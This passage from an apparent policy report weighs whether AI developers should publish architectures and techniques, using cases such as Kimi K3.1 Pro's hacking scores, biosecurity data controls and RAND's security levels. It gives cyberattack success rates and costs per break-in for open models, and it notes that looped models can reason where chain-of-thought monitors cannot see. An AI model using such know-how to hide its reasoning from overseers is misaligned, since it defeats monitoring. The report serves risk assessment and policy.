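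Before releasing the weights, Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the ordinary programming tasks. It then compared the resulting model with a version trained with that material. Each model received a program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. The programs, which included the Linux kernel, had real flaws that researchers had recently disclosed. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores.

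| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained with the security material | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but this reversed only about a sixth of the 57 points K3.1 Pro had gained over K3. The released model still matched Mythos 5 in AISI's network tests. An attacker who wanted the lost skill could also use V4.1-Flash, another open model, which scored higher on Moonshot's own test.

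Most of the 57 points probably came from training rather than design, since the one known change to K3's architecture mainly saves computation. The test is Moonshot's own, and outsiders cannot repeat it. Still, comparing versions of one model with and without certain data gives much clearer evidence than comparing models from different companies.

Removing data seems to have worked less well for Moonshot than for the developers of Evo 2, although the tests are too different to compare the sizes of the effects. One likely reason is that a model has to understand how software fails in order to repair it, and can use much of that knowledge to attack it. The genomes of human viruses are easier to separate from the rest of biology. Moonshot also started removing data only after K3's main training run. K3.1 Pro was built from K3, so the removal could not affect what K3 had already learned about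 security in that run.

### When data is a real barrier

The need for data can stop an attacker when the data is scarce, expensive to produce or under someone's control, but expense protects data only until someone publishes it. Laboratories spent decades measuring the structures in the Protein Data Bank, but anyone can now download them for free, and the data bank is the most common training dataset in Epoch AI's database. Programming knowledge is neither scarce nor controlled, which helps explain why Moonshot could remove so little of K3.1 Pro's skill.

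Some biological data meets the conditions better. *Aligning innovation and security in AI-enabled biotechnology* explains that good models need large amounts of carefully checked laboratory data, which is hard to produce and standardise because living things and experiments vary so much. A company can collect trillions of words from the web with software, but taking new measurements of how an organism behaves requires a laboratory and trained staff. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that controlling data may be one of the most effective ways to limit dangerous biology models, since computing power and code are widely available.

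One proposal sets out five Biosecurity Data Levels for data about pathogens. Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. Higher levels cover data that could help a model learn increasingly dangerous properties of viruses, and each adds stricter checks on who may use the data and for what. At the two highest levels, approved researchers would run their code on the data inside a secure computing system, which would check whatever they wanted to take out, including any model trained there. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, with deadlines for its decisions and a right of appeal.

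Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed a proposal to control a narrow band of biological data. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, who helped write the proposal, told Axios that developers have to guess which data to leave out because experts have not agreed on guidance. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes checking the users of risky models. *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026) proposes managed access to American biological data more generally, partly to make it easier for legitimate researchers to combine.

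The proposal by Bloomfield and colleagues covers only newly created data, since nobody can withdraw what is already on the web. Its protection would therefore grow slowly, as new measurements became more valuable than old ones. Other countries would also need to adopt similar rules, or researchers could publish the same data elsewhere. The proposal could still allow considerably more openness, because developers have less reason to hold back their designs or even their weights if attackers cannot get the sensitive data.

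Restrictions could also slow the response to an epidemic, a concern that *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises about the early days of that outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the controls for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, but scientists may need to share data before anyone is sure there is one.

The proposal also assumes that a model can acquire a dangerous ability only from data closely related to it. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that they would have to revise the levels if models generalised well from more ordinary data. Trump and colleagues think this may already be a concern, because very large collections of genomes from harmless organisms might also contribute to advanced capabilities. A better architecture could make the problem worse by letting a model learn more from the same data. In biology, such an architecture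 could help an attacker more than one that only saves compute.

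## Two frameworks for judging whether to publish a technique

A university team could turn AlphaFold 3's pseudocode into a working model, while a group of the same size could do little with Kimi K3's technical report. A developer therefore has to judge each technique separately, usually before knowing who will use it. Two frameworks can help. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, in RAND's report on algorithmic insights, assume a developer wants to keep a technique secret and work out what that would take.

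### What attackers and defenders gain

In February 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2 because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics replied that attackers could easily build their own, and two master's students at Brown University published a copy to prove it. Shevlane and Dafoe wanted a way to test such claims.

The first consideration is whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from other attackers. The second is whether they could understand and use it. Some publications contain everything an attack requires, while others are useless without a large investment. A language-model architecture is nearly useless to anyone without a great deal of compute.

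Publication therefore helps actors in the middle most, in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". Weaker actors can't use the knowledge, and stronger ones would probably have found it themselves. The zone differs for each part of a release. A new idea helps capable developers who came close to finding it. Code helps less capable developers, since capable ones can write their own from the paper. Weights help people who can't pay for training. For a published architecture, the zone includes follower developers such as Moonshot and Z.ai.

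The same two considerations apply to defenders, but whether they can fix the problem also depends on how many people will work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how much it costs to put in place everywhere. Even an alarming discovery may be worth publishing if the fix is cheap and quick.

Researchers often defend a risky paper by saying that someone else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore this and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Uplift measures only what a single paper adds, which makes it right for judging that paper's effect but a poor basis for a general rule. In the earlier example of a design with a 2.5-fold gain, the design saved an attacker twice as much time once many other developers stopped publishing. An industry-wide rule could therefore delay attackers considerably even if each paper adds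 little.

Shevlane and Dafoe also recommend judging a line of research as a whole, because later work may remove the limitation that makes one paper look harmless. DeepSeek's attention designs are an example from architecture. Multi-head latent attention mainly saved memory, but DeepSeek later built its sparse attention on top of it, and other developers adopted both.

The framework covers only deliberate misuse. It leaves out the benefits of publication to science and the economy, so a developer could conclude that a paper is bad for security and still have good reasons to publish it.

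### Why software flaws may be a poor guide

Researchers who find a flaw in software usually warn the company that makes it and publish the details later. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, this often works because the company can write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. They add that attackers might well have found the flaw anyway, because software has so many.

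Other fields lack such easy repairs. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete fix was to replace the whole lock system. A centrifuge blueprint helps a country enrich uranium but doesn't help its neighbour defend itself.

Shevlane and Dafoe expect AI misuse to resemble these cases more than software flaws, because it often exploits ordinary human habits. For example, criminals used an artificial voice to impersonate a company's chief executive on the phone. No patch can change people's habit of recognising each other by voice. Software that detects artificial voices might help, but attackers can train their systems to evade it, and using it on every call could require mass surveillance.

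Shevlane and Dafoe also point out that in some cases the defenders are large technology companies that could probably have made the discovery themselves, so publication adds little to their defences. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do security more harm than good in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research does.

Their examples come from a time when fake text and voices were the main worry. Cyberattacks fit the argument less well, because defenders can patch the flaws that a model finds. Anthropic gave its partners early access to Mythos Preview for this reason. But the partners needed to use the model, and knowing its architecture would not have helped them find any flaws. Publishing a design therefore has little direct defensive value even in cybersecurity, where repairs are easiest.

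### The case against relying on secrecy

Computer security has a long tradition of distrusting secrecy. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy steals the system. Hall, Mundahl and Park apply this tradition to AI in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025). They take a much more favourable view of openness than Shevlane and Dafoe, whose paper they do not discuss.

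Hall and colleagues concede that hiding how a well-built system works can make it harder to attack. But they object to using secrecy as the main protection, because it creates a false sense of security and stops outsiders from finding mistakes. Companies and governments once published "anonymised" personal data believing that nobody could identify the people in it, and took the risk seriously only after researchers published attacks that identified them. Hall and colleagues favour staged disclosure, in which the developer hears about a flaw before the public does, over having developers reveal everything at once.

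Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, support part of this argument with game theory. In their model, honest and criminal hackers choose which system to search for flaws. If several choose the same one, the chance that hacker *i* finds a flaw first is

*pᵢ* = *w*(*sᵢ*) ÷ [*w*(*s*₁) + *w*(*s*₂) + … + *w*(*sₙ*)]

where *s* is a hacker's skill and *w* rises with skill. Both groups are equally skilled, but criminals usually gain more from a flaw. Open systems cost nothing to examine, while closed ones take time and money.

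Suppose studying a closed system costs $5,000. An honest hacker who expects a $2,000 reward will stay away, but a criminal who expects $50,000 will still study it. Park and Park prove that, with enough hackers, criminals are more likely to be the first to find a flaw in a closed system than in an open one. The result holds in every equilibrium, meaning every situation in which no hacker would gain by switching targets. It assumes that at least some honest hackers can examine open systems for free, that honest hackers report the flaws they find, and that someone then fixes them.

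This reasoning applies well to flaws in a deployed model. If outsiders study a published architecture and find a way to make the model misbehave, the developer can often address it. The reasoning applies poorly to a follower developer that uses the architecture to train another model, because the original developer has nothing to repair. Kerckhoffs also expected users to keep the cipher's key secret. The weights of a closed AI model are the closest thing it has to a key, so his principle is compatible with publishing the design and guarding the weights.

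Hall and colleagues discuss misuse only briefly. They compare AI with encrypted messaging and Tor, a network that hides its users' identities. Criminals use these tools, but so do journalists and dissidents, and most security researchers support developing them. Hall and colleagues call the parallel limited and add that fears of an existential threat from AI have no equivalent in computer security. They also mention a suggestion that biosecurity is a better comparison because its weaknesses are harder to fix. Shevlane and Dafoe make a similar argument.

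### How a secret technique leaks

A developer that decides not to publish a technique still has to keep it secret. For a RAND report on this problem, published in July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, ten at a workshop in San Francisco and ten by correspondence. Most were security specialists and only one had expertise in AI research, so their judgements are better evidence of how secrets are leaked or stolen than of which ones are worth stealing.

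The report lists 44 attack routes in nine categories, including 38 from RAND's earlier work on protecting weights. The other six matter more for techniques than for weights, often because a person can see or describe a technique. For example, a spy can draw an idea out of an employee in conversation, learn it from someone who has left the company, or read it off a screen in a café. The workshop participants consistently considered human spying the greatest threat.

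Six properties determine how easily a technique leaks and how much a thief would want it:

- **Size and complexity:** a person can memorise a short idea but not a large body of code.
- **Access:** each employee who needs the technique is another possible source of a leak.
- **Medium:** the technique may exist in code, documents, weights or only in people's heads.
- **Observability:** outsiders may be able to infer it from a model's answers or speed.
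- **Transferability:** a technique that works in many kinds of model is worth more to a thief.
- **Shelf life:** its value falls when something better replaces it or another developer discovers it.

A very valuable technique can be easy to steal. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the transformer's attention mechanism as an example of an idea so compact that it could leak through an overheard phone call.

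They define five levels of protection, each meant to stop a more capable attacker. Every level includes the measures below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Budget for one operation | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | Up to $1,000 | Software that detects intruders |
| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 | Encrypted disks, sharing research only with teams that need it |
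| 3 | Crime syndicate or disloyal employee | Up to $1 million | Formal compartments, no personal devices for research |
| 4 | Leading state group on a standard operation | Up to $10 million | Networks cut off from the internet, two people needed for access, travel rules |
| 5 | Most capable state on a top-priority operation | Up to $1 billion | Isolated and shielded buildings, no remote work, living quarters on site |

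A compartment is a group of people who share one piece of sensitive information and keep it from the rest of the company. Researchers often need to combine ideas from several teams, so strict compartments slow their work. The first two levels take little effort, but the last two would change how a company operates and might require government help.

A company that keeps a design secret at level 2 should therefore expect a determined state to be able to steal it. The secrecy would mainly hold back competitors and researchers who don't steal. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, examines this problem for weights. In the model, each group finds a substitute for the withheld capability at its own rate *λ* per year. After *t* years, immediate release has added

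extra capability = *q* × *e*^(−*λt*)

where *q* is how useful the release is to that group. Commey assumes rates of 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for ordinary defenders. After one year, release has then added 0.39*q* for the attackers and 0.50*q* for the defenders, so withholding the model costs the defenders more. Opportunistic attackers with no other source gain almost the full *q*.

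The result changes for an architecture that needs a frontier-scale training run. On the day of publication, *q* is close to zero for a small criminal group and for most small defenders. A follower developer has a high *q*, so the outcome depends on how quickly it would have found a similar design. Commey's rates are illustrative, and each of the four release policies in the model is best under some assumptions. A developer can use the formula to identify which quantities to estimate, but would have to make the estimates itself.

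### Cheap methods and expensive designs

Stolen weights are useful immediately but provide only one model, while a stolen technique can improve every model its new owner trains. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences between answers. A company that had stolen the method before its publication would still have needed a model to use it on, but could then have reused it on each later generation of models.

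A thief without the compute, data and engineers to build a model, such as a criminal group, could still sell the technique to a better-equipped buyer or use it to fix a specific weakness in an existing system. Publishing the architecture would end such sales, but only because it would give every potential buyer the design for free.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that post-training and inference methods may deserve particular attention. Inference means running a trained model, and the methods include better prompts and software that lets a model use other programs. A small team can apply these methods to a model it has downloaded, whereas using a new architecture usually requires training a model from scratch.

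Low-rank adaptation, one of RAND's examples of post-training, shows where some of the saving comes from. It leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them, made by multiplying two narrow tables of numbers. For a square table as wide as Kimi K3's layers, with a typical narrow width of 16, the counts are

full table: 7,168 × 7,168 ≈ 51 million weights

correction: 2 × 7,168 × 16 ≈ 229,000 weights

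The user trains about 1/224 as many numbers. This costs far less than the $26 million estimated for K3's main training run, but K3 still would not be easy to fine-tune at home because the computer has to run the whole model.

The distinction is useful, but it sorts techniques by cost, not danger. A cheap method that makes a model more polite is no threat, while an expensive architecture could matter a great deal if a lab that copied it released the resulting weights. Post-training can also depend on expensive earlier work, as DeepSeek's R1 did on V3. Open-weight models make cheap methods worrying because someone else has already paid for the main training run.

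RAND takes no position on which techniques developers should publish. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that the decision depends on matters outside their report, including how much harm a technique could do and how likely others are to discover it independently. Shevlane and Dafoe's framework covers these matters. A developer could use it to decide whether to publish, then use RAND's levels to work out what keeping the technique secret would require.

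### Applying both to a new attention design

Suppose a developer invents a form of attention that processes long inputs with much less compute. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues classify the transformer's attention mechanism as an architecture, but FlashAttention, which computes ordinary attention with less memory traffic, as an inference method. A new architecture and a new inference method would reach different users.

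| | New attention layer | Faster code for existing attention |
|---|---|---|
| What a user still needs | Usually a full training run | A trained model and suitable chips |
| Who gains most | Follower developers and some states | Anyone who runs open-weight models, including defenders |
| Likely leaks | Conversations, departing staff, code | Mainly stolen code |
| Likely shelf life | Possibly several model generations | Until chips or models change |
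| Security flaw that defenders could patch | None | None |

Under both frameworks, publishing the new layer would mainly help follower developers. They have enough compute to use the design but may not have found it yet, which puts them in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone. They are also the kind of buyer or thief for whom RAND expects a technique to be valuable. An individual could understand the design fully and still gain almost nothing. On security alone, publication carries a modest risk through followers and gives defenders little direct help.

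RAND's properties suggest that the developer would struggle to keep the layer secret. The main idea might fit on one page, many engineers would need to know it, and unusually fast or cheap processing of long inputs could give outsiders a clue. The exact settings and the code that makes training fast would be harder to steal. The developer could publish the idea but withhold those parts, which would leave a follower with more engineering to do.

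Some designs fall between the two columns. DeepSeek added its sparse attention to an existing model by continuing that model's training, so someone copying the design with suitable open weights could skip most of the original training run. The compute needed to turn a description into a working model is therefore a better guide to risk than whether a technique counts as architecture or post-training.

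The faster code would reach many more people, but that alone does not make it dangerous. A successful simulated attack with Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42. Code that halved the cost would save the attacker $21 without making the model better at hacking. A method that raised the success rate would be much more worrying, even if it cost more to run.

The frameworks differ most in how they treat defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe count what defenders learn from a publication, while RAND's levels concern only how to prevent theft. A developer using only RAND's framework could easily conclude that a valuable design needs more protection without considering that publishing it might help defenders.

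Neither framework provides a way to measure how soon someone else would have invented the layer, or whether a follower would use it in a dangerous model and release the weights. Shevlane and Dafoe offer no scale for comparing the factors they list, and say that measuring and weighing them will take much more work. RAND's experts scored how feasible each kind of theft was, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues did not try to estimate the damage from losing a particular technique. Efficiency experiments can measure only one part of the risk, which is how much compute a design saves.

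The developer usually knows the most about its own design, but it also has a commercial reason to overstate the danger of publishing. Park and Park observe that software companies have long cited security to justify secrecy that also protects their business, and that AI companies now make similar arguments. An outside reviewer would have less reason to exaggerate, but could not judge the design without seeing the developer's unpublished tests.

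## What developers disclose now and what a rule for dangerous models could say

Each leading developer decides for itself what to publish about its designs, and those that keep their weights private publish very little. The law does little to change this. European rules let officials request a model's architecture, while California's main AI safety law does not require developers to disclose it. A rule on publishing the designs of models with dangerous capabilities would be new, but proposals for other kinds of sensitive information offer some guidance.

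### What companies publish and why

OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's architecture and size. OpenAI cited competition and safety but didn't say how much each had mattered. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month wait for "strategic" papers on generative AI, mainly to protect its lead over competitors. Chinese developers of open-weight models, by contrast, have published detailed reports, such as Moonshot's 47-page report on Kimi K3.

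*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) checked whether 13 companies had disclosed each of 100 items about their main models and how they handled those models. Only AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM and Meta described their architecture in detail. All five had also released the weights, which reveal much of the design anyway. The eight companies that gave no detailed description all had closed models.

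Companies that are open about their designs are often less open about safety. The table gives the share of items each company disclosed in three categories. "Model" covers the architecture, size, origins and running costs.

| Company and model | Weights | Model | Risks | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | Open | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| DeepSeek, R1 | Open | 75% | 20% | 20% |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | Open | 75% | 0% | 0% |
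| Anthropic, Claude 4 | Closed | 25% | 60% | 80% |
| OpenAI, o3 | Closed | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | Closed | 0% | 20% | 40% |

A law could require a company to publish its safety tests without making it publish its design, since OpenAI and Anthropic already publish roughly that much.

The reasons companies give for withholding details are mostly commercial. Anthropic explained at length why it restricted access to Mythos Preview, but in its standard answer for 27 undisclosed items in the index, it cites only competitive advantage and intellectual property. Google gives more specific reasons. It does not publish training compute because the figure, combined with the number of parameters and other details, could reveal trade secrets. It adds that "specific numbers could help bad actors triangulate even more specifics of our approach".

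Such triangulation is possible. Suppose a developer published only that a model had 104 billion active parameters, like K3, and took 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The usual rule of six operations per parameter per token then gives the amount of training text:

(1.9 × 10²⁵) ÷ (6 × 104 × 10⁹) ≈ 30 trillion tokens

That number is mainly a commercial secret, because it could help a competitor planning a similar training run but not a criminal group without the chips for one.

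One way to separate the two kinds of reason is to ask whether a company would withhold the same information about a harmless model. Midjourney disclosed none of the index's 34 items on how it built its model, which generates images and would be of little use to someone making a weapon. Competition and the fear of copyright lawsuits explain this better than safety does. The leading language-model developers may also have real safety reasons, but when a company gives both kinds, outsiders can't tell how important the safety reasons are.

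### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that includes the architecture, the number of parameters and the main design choices. The EU's AI Office, which enforces these rules, and national authorities can request this documentation and must keep it confidential. Companies that build the model into their own products receive a shorter version that also covers the architecture and number of parameters, but the developer can protect its trade secrets.

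Developers can comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The code's documentation form calls for only a general description of the architecture, for example that the model is a transformer, although the AI Office can ask for more. A thief would learn almost nothing from such a description. The code encourages developers to consider making the information public, but Wan and colleagues point out that it can't require them to. Seven of the 13 companies in the index had fully signed the code by late 2025, and xAI had signed part of it. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not signed.

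The Act exempts open-source developers from most of this paperwork if they publish the weights and information about the architecture. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act therefore neither requires nor rewards publishing the design of the most capable models.

These duties have applied since August 2025, but the EU could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the European Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after enforcement began, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.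 Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. By late November, the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). It does not require developers to disclose their models' architecture. They can also remove passages from the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

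New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier models, which cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Moses notes that no California law yet requires an outside audit. California lawmakers introduced bills on independent oversight in December, but a draft federal law would block state rules on model development for three years. Nobody has formally introduced that draft in Congress, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

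### What secrecy costs

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues that greater transparency can improve accountability, competition and public trust. Keeping an architecture secret gives up only part of these benefits, because outsiders often need other information more. For example, publishing an architecture would not show how far a model's training data overlapped with the tests used to advertise it, which none of the 13 companies in the transparency index disclosed. It also would not provide the code and prompts that others would need to repeat those tests, which only two of the companies released.

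Architecture matters for some safety questions. Developers often look for signs of bad behaviour in the text a model writes while it reasons. A looped model can do more of its reasoning between words, where it doesn't appear in that text. Outsiders who don't know whether a model loops, or how many times, can't judge how much the monitoring might miss. Shlegeris ranked architecture last among the secrets he would want to know, but he was judging publicly known architectural changes, and an unpublished one could be more important.

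Researchers who want to look inside a model mostly have to use open-weight ones. If the leading closed models have very different designs, a method for detecting deception in an open model may fail on them, and researchers would not know to expect the failure. But publication does not guarantee that anyone will check a claim. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten published papers on AI alignment, and none cited an independent test of its main claim. The sample was small, and one person assessed all the papers.

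Secrecy also makes it harder for smaller companies to compete, and for everyone else to understand the industry. IBM told the index's researchers that its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model cost about $10 million, including only $2 million for the final main training run. Few companies publish such figures, so outsiders must estimate how much the leaders' experiments cost and how much a competitor could save by copying them.

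The competitive benefit of publishing an architecture is hard to separate from the risk, because both come through follower developers. If a regulator wants more competition among frontier developers, it has to expect that less careful developers will read the paper too.

### Options between publishing and silence

A developer can delay publication, which works best when someone will use the time, for example to patch the flaws that a new model has found. No patch can make a new architecture harmless, so delaying its publication mainly postpones the open-weight models that copy it. Closed models are currently about six months ahead of open-weight models in hacking. A six-month delay would probably hold followers back by less than that, since companies such as Moonshot also develop their own designs.

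Another option is to publish the idea but withhold the training recipe and code. The protection this gives depends on the field. An outline of AlphaFold 2 was enough for Baek's group to build a similar model, while Meta had trouble copying GPT-3 even with its published settings. Withholding the recipe does least to slow the strongest followers, who also benefit most from the idea.

A developer can also share the design with regulators or vetted researchers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where 22 experts discussed models that estimate the risks of AI. Participants supported sharing general findings widely and sensitive details only with trusted technical bodies. They also wanted legal protection for people who report a risk in good faith before anyone has fixed it. Limiting who receives sensitive details could also work for architectures,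 but every recipient could leak them, so a regulator should ask only for the details it needs.

Sometimes a developer can answer a safety question without revealing the design. OpenAI, for example, has said that GPT-6 Astra's computation is at most twice as deep as GPT-4's. From this, outsiders can put an upper limit on the hidden reasoning in each step, but competitors learn little about how to build the model. The claim would be more useful if an independent evaluator had checked it.

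The last option is to withhold the design completely, which works against states only with the strong security that RAND describes.

### A published scheme with four levels

Navaie proposes a detailed scheme for choosing between these options when publishing research on whether AI systems are safe. Such a paper may need to include dangerous prompts or weights to support its claims. The right-hand column below shows how the scheme's levels could apply to an architecture.

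| Level | Navaie's scheme | For an architecture |
|---|---|---|
| L0: public | Code, evaluation methods, summary results and, where legal, data | Full technical report |
| L1: public with redactions | The same, without sensitive prompts, weights or attack details | The idea, without exact sizes or training settings |
| L2: controlled access | Sensitive material goes to vetted outsiders | Full design for a government institute or chosen researchers |
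| L3: delayed release | The reason for the restriction now, the material once risks fall | A notice now, the report later |

A review committee has to approve each restriction. It includes the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert in the field. A company can replace the outside expert with its own safety team if the knowledge is proprietary, but more serious safety claims still need a named external reviewer. The committee must answer five points in writing:

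- who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale
- how likely and how serious the harm is
- whether redaction or controlled access would reduce it
- which level applies
- when, or under what conditions, to reconsider

If any answer is missing, the committee cannot approve the restriction. Its members sign an entry in a public log that states the level, the kind of material withheld and the review date. Anyone can challenge the restriction, and at least half the members of the committee that hears the challenge must be new.

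The scheme puts the burden of proof on whoever wants secrecy, and the signatures make it harder to use safety as an excuse. Navaie compares it to drug development, where companies publish the plans and side effects of their trials but not how to make the drug. For AI, this would mean publishing the safety evidence and keeping the sensitive parts of the method private.

Architectures raise two problems that Navaie's scheme was not designed to solve. The outside reviewers would learn a valuable secret, so the company would have to trust them or choose reviewers who already work under strict security. The public log could also help competitors, who would learn from an entry about a restricted attention design that the company had found something worth hiding. Strong teams often gain a lot from knowing that an approach works. Entries for architectures might have to use broad categories, with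 the details going only to a regulator.

Navaie tested a scoring system for research papers by applying it to eight published papers, but that test did not cover the committee or the log. Nobody knows yet how often companies would agree to release something they had wanted to keep secret.

### Six questions for a publication decision

A rule for dangerous-capability models could require developers to answer six questions before publishing a significant technique:

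1. **Is it already public or easy to infer?** If open papers, released weights or the model's behaviour reveal the technique, withholding it protects almost nothing. A clear guide that combines scattered ideas can still help attackers, so the developer should compare the whole publication with what is available.
2. **How large is the gain at the attacker's scale?** For a design that saves compute, the relevant gain is the one at the size of the dangerous model. For other techniques, the developer should measure how much more often an attack succeeds.
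3. **Who has the missing resources?** A technique that needs a frontier-scale training run helps followers and states. One that works on downloaded weights helps many more people.
4. **Is it specific to a dangerous capability?** A better way to process long texts has many uses, while a method for exploiting software flaws has few.
5. **What do defenders and science gain?** The developer should ask whether they need the technique itself or only a model that uses it.
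6. **Can the release be undone?** A company can close a researcher's account, but it cannot recall a paper or downloaded weights.

For the second question, the developer can convert a compute gain into time saved, as in the earlier example of an attacker waiting for costs to fall. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, a 1.25-fold gain saves at most about 2.4 months and a tenfold gain saves at most 25 months.

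If the technique is already public, the developer can publish whatever the other answers are, so it should not simply add the answers up into a score. It can also publish if the gain is small and not specific to a dangerous capability. If the gain is large but only followers could use it, a delay or a partial release may be enough, with the full design available to a regulator. If the technique is specific to a dangerous capability and many attackers have everything else they need, the developer should withhold it unless defenders need the technique itself and can act on it before attackers do. When the answers are uncertain, the developer should start with the more limited release, since it can publish more later.

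Someone would have to decide what counts as a small gain. The limit could be three months of saved time, though any number would be a judgement. The limit should also apply to the total gain from a series of related papers. Otherwise a company could publish five designs that each save followers two months and pass the test every time, even though together the designs could save ten months.

The rule could let a company keep a harmless design secret for commercial reasons, as long as the company did not describe the decision as a safety measure. An outside reviewer would check any safety claim against the six answers, including the experiments behind the estimated gain. A rule in one country would not bind developers elsewhere, but it could delay the spread of techniques that that country's companies discover first.

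### Three decisions

The first of these three examples is a new attention design for a model that is good at hacking. The design reduces training compute by a factor of 1.25. The second is a cheap post-training method that makes language models much better at hacking. The third is the complete recipe for a biology model with dangerous capabilities, including its architecture, data mixture and settings.

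| Question | Attention design | Hacking method | Biology recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already public? | Similar designs are | No | Parts are, the combination is not |
| Gain for an attacker | About 2.4 months | More successful attacks | Possibly most of the missing knowledge |
| Who can use it? | Followers and some states | Anyone who can fine-tune open weights | Groups the size of a university laboratory, if they have the data |
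| Specific to a danger? | No | Yes | Yes, mainly through the data |
| Benefit to defenders and science | Cheaper models, better understanding | Mostly from the finished model | Large, but much of it is possible without the dangerous parts |
| Can it be undone? | No, but copying takes a new training run | No, and attackers can use it right away | No, but restricted data can stay restricted |

**The attention design should normally be public.** It would cut the cost of a run like K3's from $26 million to about $21 million, which changes little for a criminal group. Followers would save some time, and so would researchers and companies that want cheaper models. The design should be public even though the developer's model is good at hacking, because the design does not contain that skill.

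A much larger gain could change the conclusion. If the design had a gain of 10 at frontier scale, and nobody outside the company knew of anything similar, publishing it could bring forward a dangerous open-weight model by up to two years. The developer should then give the details to a regulator and delay the paper, with a fixed date for reviewing the decision. If an open-weight model with the same design appeared before that date, the developer would have no reason to wait longer.

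**The hacking method should stay private, even though it is much cheaper to use.** K3.1 Pro, which attackers can already download, succeeded in three of ten attempts on AISI's simulated small-company network, at a cost of about $140 per successful break-in. If the method raised that to six in ten, the cost would fall to about $70. It would be far more serious if the method let K3.1 Pro break into networks like Zero Energy, where all 12 of its attempts failed, because attackers could then reach targets that they might not have been able to reach just by spending more.

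The developer could give defenders access to the trained model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and share the method with government testers so they know what open-weight models may soon be able to do. It should reconsider withholding the method from publication once others have published an equivalent.

It can be hard to judge whether a method is specific to hacking, because general training in programming also improves hacking. A developer could train the same model with and without the method, then compare the gains on hacking tests and ordinary programming tasks. If both improve by similar amounts, the method is general, and restricting it would also hold back useful software. If hacking improves much more, the developer should treat the method as specific. A general method that greatly increases hacking skill would still need a review under the second question.

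**A rule should treat the data that makes a biology model dangerous separately from the rest of the recipe.** More groups have enough compute to train a biology model than a language model, so a complete recipe could give them much of what they still lack. But most researchers who want to study proteins or design medicines do not need the dangerous data.

The developer could publish the architecture with a demonstration model trained on safer data, and test whether that model had gained the dangerous capability anyway. If it had not, the developer could keep the sensitive data and the settings chosen for it under controlled access, and vetted researchers could use them for work on vaccines or detection. If the safer model was dangerous too, the architecture itself would need protection. That protection would have to cover any detailed description as well as the code, because outsiders used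 AlphaFold 3's pseudocode to build their own versions of the model.
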